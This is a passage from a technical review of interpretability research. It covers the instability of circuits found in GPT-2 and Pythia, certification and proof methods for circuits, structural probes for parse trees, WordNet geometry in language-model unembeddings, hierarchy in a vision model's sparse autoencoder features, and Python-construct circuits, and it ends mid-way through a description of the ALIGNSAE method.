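Paraphrasing can have a much larger effect than the average of 0.80 suggests. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Méloux and colleagues had not paraphrased the agreement prompts, so the two results do not conflict directly. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in the indirect-object task and a year-comparison task. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the same task in endless ways.

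Wu and colleagues reduced the effect of resampling by weighting each gradient by how much u's output changes during that step. In the example above, if the whole rise of 2 happens in the second step, the score becomes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Circuits found this way were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG, and often more so, but they still differed between templates. Training models with very few nonzero weights did not clearly help. The overlap between templates rose, but on one of the two tasks, the overlap with an unrelated task rose by a similar amount.

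*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is the broadest test. It tested combinations of seven analyst choices, such as how to disable components and how to score the result. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 7,561 of 15,840 combinations produced a circuit, and the median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%. The low overlap is partly due to differences in circuit size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit contained entirely in a 200-edge one has an overlap of only 5%.

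Mahale's results on location are more relevant to probes. The circuit lay mainly in early layers in 48% of cases and mainly in late layers in 44%. Two circuits of equal size fell mainly in different parts of the model (early, middle or late layers) 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. A discovered circuit is therefore a somewhat better guide to location than a random one.

### Two disjoint circuits that pass every test

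Researchers usually judge a circuit by three properties. Faithfulness, as before, is how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is disabled. Completeness means that the circuit contains everything the network uses for the behaviour. By the test that Wang and colleagues used, a complete circuit C and the full network N should still behave alike after losing the same components K, for every choice of K within C:

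F(C without K) ≈ F(N without K),

where F is the score on the task. A weaker test, common in automated work, removes the whole circuit and checks that the rest of the network fails.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary components. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines several versions of minimality. The weakest, quasi-minimality, requires only one component whose removal makes the circuit unfaithful. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single component makes it unfaithful, and subset-minimal if removing any group of components does. It is cardinally minimal if no smaller faithful circuit exists.

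A toy network from the same paper shows how little these tests may settle. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The components compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0,

and the network combines all six with ⊕. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | Full network | Circuit {v₁} | v₂ | v₄ | Circuit {v₂, v₄} |
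|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no component, yet both match the network on every input. Both are also complete. For instance, removing v₂ leaves x₁ ⊕ x₂ in both the circuit and the full network. Both are subset-minimal, since neither v₂ nor v₄ alone gives the right output. Only cardinal minimality favours {v₁}, but this preference for small circuits is not evidence about the network, where removing v₂ or v₄ changes the output just as removing v₁ does.

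### Disjoint circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their search uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, with loss terms for accuracy, sparsity and completeness. After finding one circuit, they added a penalty for reusing its edges and searched again. They set all edges outside the circuit to zero, which is a harsher test than replacing them with activations from another prompt.

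This gave two circuits on the indirect-object task, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Without either circuit, the rest of the model was right about 46% of the time, close to guessing. The two circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 of GPT-2's 32,491 edges. On eight other data sets, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and had accuracies above 91%.

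Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. They take this as evidence that no common core exists, but some of their other results suggest that one does. The 11 edges alone were more than 90% accurate, and just three of them reached 86.7%. When the search was barred from using those three, it found no circuit above 80%. It succeeded without those edges only after the prompts were split by the order of the names. Within each group, the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed without detecting which name is repeated.

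The three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. In the map by Wang and colleagues, this head is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logits of names they attend to. Since none of the edges feeds its queries or keys, it probably attends to all tokens about equally and lowers the logit of the repeated name most. That would be enough to give Mary a higher logit than John without the S-inhibition heads or the regular name movers.

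So distinct circuits can be equally faithful, at least on a test that compares only two names. Circuits overlap more under a stricter test. Chen and colleagues also used another search method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. The lowest overlap between two runs was 0.06 when the circuits had to get the task right, and 0.34, still far from a unique map, when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

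### Different edges, same mechanism?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) tested whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. The words came from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a control condition mixed all four. The ACDC method produced 75 circuits, one for each of three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models. Each circuit outperformed 100 random sets of the same number of edges.

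Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which might suggest separate mechanisms for rare and common words. To check, Makou and colleagues started with a core of edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
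|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The supposedly specialised edges helped almost as much on the other conditions, while random edges added only 0.01 to 0.03. Circuits from repeated samples of one band also performed equally well on each other's test prompts, even where only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three. When Makou and colleagues swapped final-token activations between bands, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. They conclude that the search returns one of many interchangeable sets of edges for a single mechanism.

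A circuit's measured accuracy depends on the test's level of detail. An edge-level test keeps only the connections (edges) in the circuit. The more common source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, the core had an accuracy of 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level. The core therefore needs more edges to do the whole task, but a researcher using only the source-level test would conclude that it is sufficient. It matters little which condition the additional edges come from. Adding edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in all but the smallest model.

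These tests can detect separate mechanisms. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, and direct ablation confirmed that six of them used different components for the two rules. The same analysis then found differences in structure and function. But the copying circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands were only 72% accurate on rarer words, which Makou and colleagues attribute to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They did not test for specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component.

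Mahale rejects the idea that the circuits in the indirect-object study are versions of one mechanism, because their functional agreement was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, Mahale changed the method, while Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words. Mahale's collection may also include many weak circuits. Just over half of the circuits in it came from a metric that rejected only 13 of 3,960 candidates, while the metric for sufficiency rejected 78%. The evidence for a single mechanism is therefore fairly good for copying when one search method is used, but much weaker for circuits found with different methods.

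### What certificates and proofs guarantee

Another response to instability is to keep only the parts of a circuit that survive changes to the data. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with any existing search method. It makes 1,000 random subsets of the examples by deleting each example with probability p, then runs the search on every subset. A component enters the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, allowing for sampling error, and stays out if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise, the method abstains and also leaves the component out.

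The certificate covers each decision to include or exclude a component. With 99.9% confidence, the decision stays the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the ratio is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single edit. With p = 0.99, the guarantee covers 59 edits, but each search uses only about 1% of the data. The runs together take only about 2.4 times as much computation as a single search because they can share most of their calculations.

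The certificate does not cover components on which the method abstained, so one of them could still join the circuit after an edit. It also does not cover a different search method or a different way of disabling components. Paraphrasing a whole set of prompts counts as one substitution per prompt, which would usually exceed the limit. A stable decision can still be wrong, just as P-NET's importance scores were consistent across seeds even when the labels were shuffled.

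Certification made circuits smaller. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, certified circuits reached 100% accuracy with 13% of the edges, compared with 30% for plain EAP-IG. For image classes in ResNet-101, a vision network, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the components, while uncertified ones reached 83% with 70%. The image results are harder to interpret because Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On a set of photographs that classifiers usually get wrong, the full network scored 7% and the certified circuits 94%, so these circuits were not reproducing the network's behaviour.

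In February 2026, Hadad and colleagues showed how to prove that a circuit stays faithful over a continuous range of inputs. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. A verification program then proves that their outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every input in the range. A second kind of proof allows the values given to the disabled components to vary. These proofs rule out failures that testing on examples can miss. On CIFAR-10, 46.5% of the circuits found by ordinary sampling held up across the whole input range. The proven circuits all did, and they were only slightly larger (19 filters on average, compared with 16). But finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

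So far the method works only on small vision networks, and a proof covers only small changes around the chosen inputs. Proving that a circuit is faithful also does not make it unique. In the toy network, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both provably faithful on every possible input. Hadad and colleagues can prove that a circuit is minimal under certain conditions, but both of these circuits are subset-minimal.

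### Where this leaves a probe

These studies did not test probes that rely on unstable circuits, so the effect on such probes can only be inferred. One interpretation is that the instability makes a circuit unfit as a prior. In the toy network, a probe restricted to {v₁} can read x₂ but not x₁, so a researcher might conclude that the network computes its output without representing x₁. A probe restricted to the equally good circuit {v₂, v₄} reads x₁ perfectly, so the conclusion depends on which circuit the search returns.

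Under this interpretation, the probe should read every component, perhaps with a mild penalty on those outside the circuit, and researchers should then intervene on the direction it finds. Strictly masking those outside components would be defensible only if the result held for several circuits from different settings and not for random sets of components of the same size.

On the other reading, researchers should carry over the mechanism, not the list of edges. The results on copying support this, since almost all the attention heads known to perform copying were in the core shared by every condition, while only 1–2% of the edges specific to one condition recurred in all three samples. A researcher would then repeat the search, keep what appears in most runs, as Makou and colleagues recommend, and place the probe where the mechanism should have written its result. For the indirect-object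 task, that could be the residual stream at the word "to", after the S-inhibition heads. The residual stream adds up the contributions of all routes, so the probe does not depend on which edges carried the information, but it may also pick up information from outside the mechanism.

The second interpretation is easier to apply because probes read components, not edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges but only 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, and in Mahale's simulations, random sets of 1,000 edges touched all 156. Chen and colleagues' two circuits each have more than 1,000 edges, so they may involve mostly the same components despite sharing few edges. Switching from one to the other would then hardly change what a probe can read, but neither would restrict the probe much. An edge-level circuit can serve as a mask only if it is small or concentrated in a few components.

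Under either interpretation, the prompts used to find the circuit should have the same templates as the probe's data. Otherwise, the probe could be reading components from a circuit that the model hardly uses for that data, as with the two groups of agreement sentences in GPT-2.

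## Whether models follow human hierarchies: parse trees, WordNet and Python syntax

Every study can use the same copy of a hierarchy such as WordNet, whereas a circuit map can change each time researchers repeat the search. But the model may organise its concepts differently from the hierarchy. For example, an SAE should treat "corgi" as a special case of "dog" only if the model's activations for the two words are related in a similar way. To test whether models follow a hierarchy, researchers have turned hierarchies into predictions about distances and angles, which they can measure.

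### Parse trees as squared distances

A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "was" links to "chef", although "store" stands right next to it. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether language models represent such trees. Their structural probe is a matrix B that should satisfy, for every two words i and j in a sentence,

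‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j),

where hᵢ is the activation of word i and d(i, j) is the number of links on the path between the two words. Training chooses B to minimise

Σ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |,

where the outer sum runs over sentences that linguists have parsed and n is the number of words in each. One matrix has to work for every sentence, so the probe cannot fit each tree separately.

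According to *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, "chef" is one link from "was" in the example sentence, and "store" is four. The path from "store" to "was" runs through "chef", so "store" and "chef" are three links apart. Suppose the activations are (0, 0, 5) for "was", (1, 0, −2) for "chef" and (1, √3, 5) for "store", and that B keeps the first two entries and drops the third, which is unrelated to syntax.

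| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| chef, was | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| chef, store | 3 | 52 | 3 |
| store, was | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Hewitt and Manning build a tree from the distances by connecting all the words so that the total distance is as small as possible. Before B is applied, this method would attach "was" to "store", but afterward it correctly connects "was" to "chef" and "chef" to "store".

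Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones, but left the reason open. The example suggests a possible reason. The step from "was" to "chef" is at right angles to the step from "chef" to "store", so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths, 1 and 3, add up to 4, just as links add up along a path. Plain distances cannot add up this way when a tree branches. If a word has three neighbours, each is one link from it and two links from the others, so every pair of neighbours would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the word, which is impossible for three points.

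A second matrix, the depth probe, is trained so that ‖Bhᵢ‖² matches a word's depth in the tree, which gives the direction of each link. The table gives results on news text for ELMo and for BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words. The last column shows how often the depth probe found the top word of the tree.

| What the probe reads | Links recovered | Top word found |
|---|---|---|
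| Word order only (link each word to the next) | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Weighted average of nearby word vectors | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| Word vectors passed through an untrained layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The most informative baseline is the untrained layer, which mixes information between words in the same way as ELMo but with random weights. Training raised the share of recovered links by 17 percentage points over this baseline. The trees also take up only a small part of the activation, since a matrix B with 64 to 128 rows did as well as one with 1,024.

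These controls change the activations but not the trees. Hewitt and Manning did not train the probe on scrambled trees or on trees from a different theory of grammar, so the results don't show that this kind of tree fits best.

### What else the structural probe responds to

Word meaning is a possible confound. A probe might link "chef" to "was out of food" because chefs need food, without using the grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this by replacing words in the test sentences with pseudowords, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", while keeping the parse trees the same. They compared the structural probe with a baseline that ignores the words and returns the most common links for a sentence of that length. With pseudowords, BERT's lead over this baseline, measured by the correlation between predicted and true parse-tree distances,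 fell from 0.078 to 0.037. For RoBERTa, a similar model, it fell from 0.074 to 0.017, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than linking each word to the next (0.580 against 0.584).

Part of the probe's score therefore comes from meaning. But the probes were trained only on normal sentences, so some of the drop may be due to unfamiliar words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax. With a different probe, which learns to recover the links directly, BERT still scored 20.4 percentage points above the word-vector baseline on the nonsense sentences.

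The distance between words in a sentence is another confound. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on BERT-large and two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes were more likely to link words that were close together. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words reduced accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the probes did much better than the raw activations, but they did no better on links ten levels deep in the tree. The predictability of a word had little effect on the probes' accuracy.

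A model could also contain an accurate parse tree without relying on it. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) measured probe accuracy in 32 models and compared it with how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical variant. The structural probe's accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in grammatical performance, which was not statistically significant. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between words like "herself" and the noun they refer to showed a significant relationship. The researchers are cautious about this result because the accuracy of a control probe, trained on word meanings instead of syntax, was highly correlated with performance on a different grammatical test, on irregular word forms.

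Agarwal and colleagues also tested subject-verb agreement in individual sentences. They checked whether the probe had linked the subject to the verb, and this matched whether the model preferred the correct sentence only 40–60% of the time. Researchers still use the structural probe, for instance in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), and it finds tree structure that word order and untrained layers cannot explain. But its accuracy is a poor guide to how a model handles grammar, and only interventions could show whether the model uses the tree.

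### WordNet as a set of right angles

Unlike a parse tree, which organises the words of a single sentence, WordNet organises concepts in general. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived what WordNet's hierarchy should look like inside a model. They studied the unembedding, the matrix at the end of a language model that holds one vector g(y) for each token y. The model computes the logit of y as the dot product of its final activation with g(y), so adding a vector ℓ to that activation changes the logit by ℓ·g(y).

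Suppose ℓ represents "animal". Adding it should make animal words more likely without favouring birds over fish, or else it would represent a mixture of "animal" and something more specific. So every animal word must have the same dot product with ℓ. Words that don't refer to animals should have a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues use the dot product shared by the animal words to set the length of ℓ, so that the concept has a magnitude as well as a direction.

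The relation between general and specific concepts follows from this. Take two dimensions, with the vectors

animal = (2, 0), bird = (2, 1), fish = (2, −1).

Adding the animal vector to the final activation raises the logits of words at the bird and fish positions by 4 each, so their relative probabilities stay the same. The difference between bird and animal is (0, 1), which is at right angles to (2, 0). In general, Park and colleagues prove that

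ℓ_parent · (ℓ_child − ℓ_parent) = 0,

provided that such vectors exist. A child concept is therefore its parent plus an orthogonal offset. Differences between siblings, such as bird − fish, are also orthogonal to the parent. A category with several members becomes a polytope, a shape with one corner per member: a triangle for mammal, bird and fish, and a tetrahedron if reptile is added.

To test this, Park and colleagues took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. They first whitened the unembedding vectors, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction:

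g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄),

where γ(y) is the original vector and γ̄ is the average over the vocabulary. They then estimated each concept's vector from the words that belong to it, looking for a direction in which those words all have nearly the same high value.

Park and colleagues left out 30% of each concept's words when estimating its vector. If the theory is right, the left-out words should have a projection of 1 onto the vector, on a scale set by the vector's length, and random words should have a projection of 0. The average projections were close to these values. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the average for the left-out words also dropped to about 0. The cosine between a parent's vector and its child's offset was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, and the results for Llama-3-8B were similar.

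Park and colleagues also calculated how adding a vector for one contrast changes the logits for other contrasts. The table shows average changes in the difference between two groups of words, with standard deviations over word pairs.

| Vector added | Change for the same contrast | Change for a contrast lower in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
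| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, the more specific contrast hardly changes, but the standard deviations show that individual pairs change quite a lot. A shift of 1.22 in the logit difference multiplies the odds between a particular mammal word and a particular reptile word by about 3.4. The theory therefore holds for groups of words but not precisely for single words. The change in each logit is a dot product of two vectors in the unembedding space, so it is the same whatever the prompt. This means the test describes the geometry in another way and doesn't provide evidence about the network's earlier layers.

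### Would random concepts look the same?

Critics of the first version of this work argued that such geometry appears for almost any set of concepts. They got similar plots when they repeated the analysis with categories of randomly chosen words and with an untrained unembedding matrix. Words for joy also appeared to be orthogonal to sadness, though one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

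If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors orthogonal, regardless of what the words mean. Gemma-2B has too few dimensions for this, with 2,048 for about 256,000 tokens. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, with a typical cosine of 1/√2048, or about 0.02.

But this alone cannot produce the main result. If the vectors for parent and child were orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the child's offset would be −0.71, not 0. The plot of joy and sadness did not include an estimated vector for joy. When one is estimated from the same word lists, the cosine between sadness and "sadness − joy" is 0.68. As expected, the two emotions don't have the relationship that the theory predicts for parent and child.

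A more serious problem is that the child's words are a subset of the parent's. Suppose a made-up parent concept consists of "soup", "Tuesday", "anger" and "bridge", and its child consists of "soup" and "Tuesday". Give the four words orthogonal vectors of length 1, and let each concept's vector be the average of its words, which is simpler than the estimator used by Park and colleagues. Then

parent · child = 2 × (1/4 × 1/2) = 1/4 and parent · parent = 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4,

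so parent · (child − parent) is exactly zero. These concepts mean nothing, yet they satisfy the theorem perfectly.

In a later version of their paper, Park and colleagues added controls for these objections. When they replaced each parent with a randomly selected concept, the cosine was far from zero, so the result is not simply due to high dimensionality. But this control does not address the subset problem, because a random parent usually doesn't contain the child's words. When they kept the true parents and shuffled the vectors among the words, the orthogonality remained. The critics were therefore right that the original test could not distinguish a meaningful hierarchy from a meaningless one.

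Park and colleagues then estimated each concept's vector from its own random 70% of words, so a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. In the example, if the parent's sample leaves out "Tuesday" but the child's includes it, the parent's vector becomes the average of the other three words, and the cosine changes from 0 to −0.41. For larger concepts with unrelated words, the same calculation gives about −0.24 if the child has half as many words as the parent. They found a cosine of around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors, but it stayed close to zero for the real ones. Real animal words have something in common, so leaving some out hardly changes the animal vector.

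The shuffled control uses the same whitened vectors, number of dimensions and word lists as the real test, and differs only in which vector is assigned to each word. The result is therefore good evidence that the unembedding reflects WordNet's hierarchy. The vectors for sibling concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" provide further evidence. They are similar in the real unembedding, as they should be if both contain the animal vector, but nearly orthogonal in the shuffled one.

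The polytopes are much weaker evidence. Any three vectors that don't lie on one line form a triangle, and in 2,048 dimensions a random fourth vector will almost never fall inside it. The theory also predicts that the words of each category gather at that category's corner, but in Gemma they are somewhat scattered.

The results are also limited to the unembedding. Park and colleagues point out that their whitening method works only for the final layer and that the geometry of earlier layers is an open question. Most probes and SAEs use activations from those earlier layers. Researchers therefore assume more than this experiment shows when they apply SAE architectures that build in this geometry, such as the one in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), to earlier layers.

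### Which words appear together

Even if the geometry is real, it may not have the purpose that Park and colleagues had in mind. They derived it from a requirement about control: it should be possible to change one concept without disturbing others. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive similar geometry from how often words appear near each other. Their measure is

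M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the two words, and P_ij is how often they occur together. It is zero if they occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they do so three times as often.

On average, M falls with the number of links between two words in WordNet. For a small taxonomy of organisms, Nava and Wyart use the fitted curve 1.967 · e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of links. On this curve, words one link apart occur together about 1.8 times as often as they would by chance, and words two links apart about 1.2 times as often.

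Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, produces vectors whose dot products roughly match M. If the dot product depends only on the distance in the tree, some of the right angles follow immediately. "Animal" is one link from both "bird" and "fish", so

animal · (bird − fish) = M(1) − M(1) = 0.

Nava and Wyart also prove that the main directions of variation should split the tree from coarse to fine. In the taxonomy of organisms, the first direction is roughly the same for all the words, the second separates plants from animals, and the third and fourth separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They tested this on many 15-word subtrees of WordNet. The predicted directions matched those in word2vec and in Gemma-2B's unembedding substantially better than they did when the words were shuffled. This was true with and without whitening, which is further evidence that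 whitening does not create the hierarchy.

Nava and Wyart then repeated the parent–child test of Park and colleagues on artificial vectors built from the fitted curve, again using separate 70% samples. The offsets were nearly orthogonal to the parents, as in Gemma, and shuffling the parents broke this pattern. It isn't surprising that these vectors reflect WordNet, since they were built from WordNet distances, but the result shows that a steady fall in co-occurrence is enough to produce this pattern without a mechanism that handles hierarchies.

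The match between WordNet and the model comes from statistics that any model trained on English text will encounter, so it is likely to be robust, which supports using WordNet as a prior. But this origin also weakens the case for WordNet, because it means the geometry is no evidence that the model uses "is a" relations when it reasons, for example to conclude that an owl is an animal because it is a bird. The analysis also leaves out words with several meanings, which a model can only interpret from context.

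### The ImageNet taxonomy in a vision model

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a hierarchy in DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, with no category labels or word statistics to learn from. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose 1,000 classes come from WordNet. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on each of the model's 40 layers and recorded which classes activated each feature.

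For a feature that fires on a set of classes C, they find the lowest common hypernym h, which is the smallest WordNet category that contains all of C. The feature's coverage is

coverage = |C| / |L(h)|,

where L(h) is the set of all ImageNet classes in that category. If a data set contained only two kinds of whale, orcas and grey whales, a feature that fired on just these two would have a coverage of 2/2 = 1. If it also fired on a warship, the smallest category containing all three might be "physical object", with hundreds of classes, and coverage would drop almost to zero. A second measure, height, is the average number of links from the classes in C up to h, so it shows how general the category is. The two measures are useful together because a feature that fires on a single class always has a coverage of 1.

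At layer 24, most features fired either on one class or on many unrelated ones. One exception fired on seven kinds of bird, but its coverage was only 0.119 because ImageNet has many more. By layer 36, 90 features exactly matched a category of two or more classes, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays. Olson and colleagues write in their discussion that early layers align more strongly with the taxonomy, but their results show the opposite.

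Olson and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with a scrambled taxonomy, but the number of matches expected by chance can be estimated roughly. The 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and in a tree at most 500 of those pairs can be complete two-class categories. If all 12,288 features fired on random pairs, about 12 at most would match a category exactly. Random sets of three or more classes would match even less often. So the 90 exact matches are more than chance would produce, although they make up less than 1% of the features.

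However, scrambling the class names would be an easy control to pass. Sharks and rays are related, but they also have similar shapes and usually appear in photographs of blue water. A feature for "grey shape under water" could have perfect coverage of the category without representing anything about zoology. A more demanding control would compare WordNet with a tree that groups classes by colour, shape and background. If both trees matched the model equally well, appearance would be the simpler explanation. Categories where the two trees disagree, such as those whose members look very different, would be more useful for testing this.

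### Python constructs grouped by form

Code has an exact grammar, which makes it a good place to test which kind of hierarchy a model follows. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) maps 106 Python constructs in a small eight-layer transformer that OpenAI released in 2025. The model was trained so that most of its units are inactive on any given input. The constructs are 43 elements of Python's syntax, such as loops and imports, and 63 built-in objects, such as the function `print`.

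Wilam generated 50 snippets of code for each of 1,276 pairs of a syntax element and a built-in object. He calls these all possible combinations, but 43 × 63 is 2,709, so the snippets seem to cover fewer than half of them. To find the circuit for a syntax element, he kept only the units that were active whichever built-in object it appeared with. "Circuit" has a weaker meaning here than in earlier sections, since Wilam chose units by their activity and did not intervene on them.

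A unit that responds to `break` could be detecting either the statement or just the word. Wilam therefore wrote checker prompts in which the word appears without its function, for example in a comment, in a text string or in a variable name like `breakdown_count`. If A is the set of units in the circuit and B is the set of units active on the checker prompts, then

concept fraction = |A without B| / |A|.

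The table shows results for layer 5. The higher the threshold, the more active a unit must be to count.

| Constructs | Concept fraction, low threshold | Concept fraction, high threshold | Units behind the high-threshold figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `import`, `from … import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass`, `assert` | 30.4% | 62.5% | 10 of 16 |
| 18 other keywords, such as `for`, `if` and `return` | 9.0% | 58.2% | 32 of 55 |
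| 34 built-in objects | 3.0% | 0% | 0 of 36 |

Syntax elements had a higher concept fraction than built-in objects in all nine combinations of settings, so the model represents more about syntax elements than just their keywords. The 62.5% figure comes from only 16 units across six constructs, which makes it less impressive. The result for built-in objects is partly due to the method, because keeping only the units that respond to `print` in every context removes any that represent what `print` does in a particular context.

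Wilam's main finding about organisation is that the six constructs in the first row have similar concept-only units. Their meanings have little in common. For example, `import` loads code from elsewhere, `break` leaves a loop and `assert` checks a condition. According to Wilam, the six share a grammatical form, since each is a single statement with no indented block beneath it. If he is right, a prior based on grammatical form would fit these units better than one based on meaning, which would wrongly group `break` with loops and separate it from `import`.

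The evidence for this is still weak. The six form a single cluster at layer 3, but in later layers, including layer 5, the clustering algorithm splits them across at least two branches. The explanation also doesn't quite fit the groups, since `return` has no indented block either but is in the second row. Most of the six, such as `break` and `pass`, cannot take a built-in object as an argument, so the snippets must contain that object elsewhere, which may make them resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the constructs.

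All 106 constructs had a non-empty circuit at every setting, and Wilam takes this as evidence that the model has dedicated circuitry for each of them. He argues that no unit would remain after so many comparisons if activity were random. But a unit that is active on all Python code would remain in every circuit. A better control would randomly assign the snippets to 106 made-up constructs and apply the same procedure. Any units that remained would show how much of each circuit is common to Python code in general.

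Wilam names ablation as a next step. Disabling the concept-only units for `break` should impair the model's handling of `break`. If grammatical form is what matters, disabling them should also affect `import` and `pass` more than `for` and `while`.

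## Binding a list of concepts to sparse autoencoder features

Ordinary SAEs often fail to give each human concept a separate feature, as researchers found in both DINOv2 and GPT-2. Training an SAE only to reconstruct activations does not require it to divide them up as a person would. Researchers can instead assign concepts to some features in advance and train the SAE to match labelled examples.

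If the loss rewards a unit for firing on questions about birthplaces, its firing on them is evidence only that training worked. Other tests are needed to show whether the network uses what the unit detects.

### Six concept slots and 10,000 free features

In *ALIGNSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people so that it could answer questions such as "Where was Angela Maddox Gates born?" They then froze the model and trained an SAE on its activations. Their prior is a list of six relations that connect a person to a fact: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city.

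The encoder produces feature strengths in two parts,

z = [z_concept ; z_rest].

The first part has one slot for each relation, and the second has 10,000 free features for everything else in the activation. Yang and colleagues call their list an ontology, but the method uses only the six names. It does not use links between concepts, such as logical rules.

Training combines four losses. The first, L_SAE, is the standard SAE loss, with a weight of 0.001 on sparsity.

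The alignment loss ties each relation r to its slot:

L_align = −log( exp(z_r) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) ),

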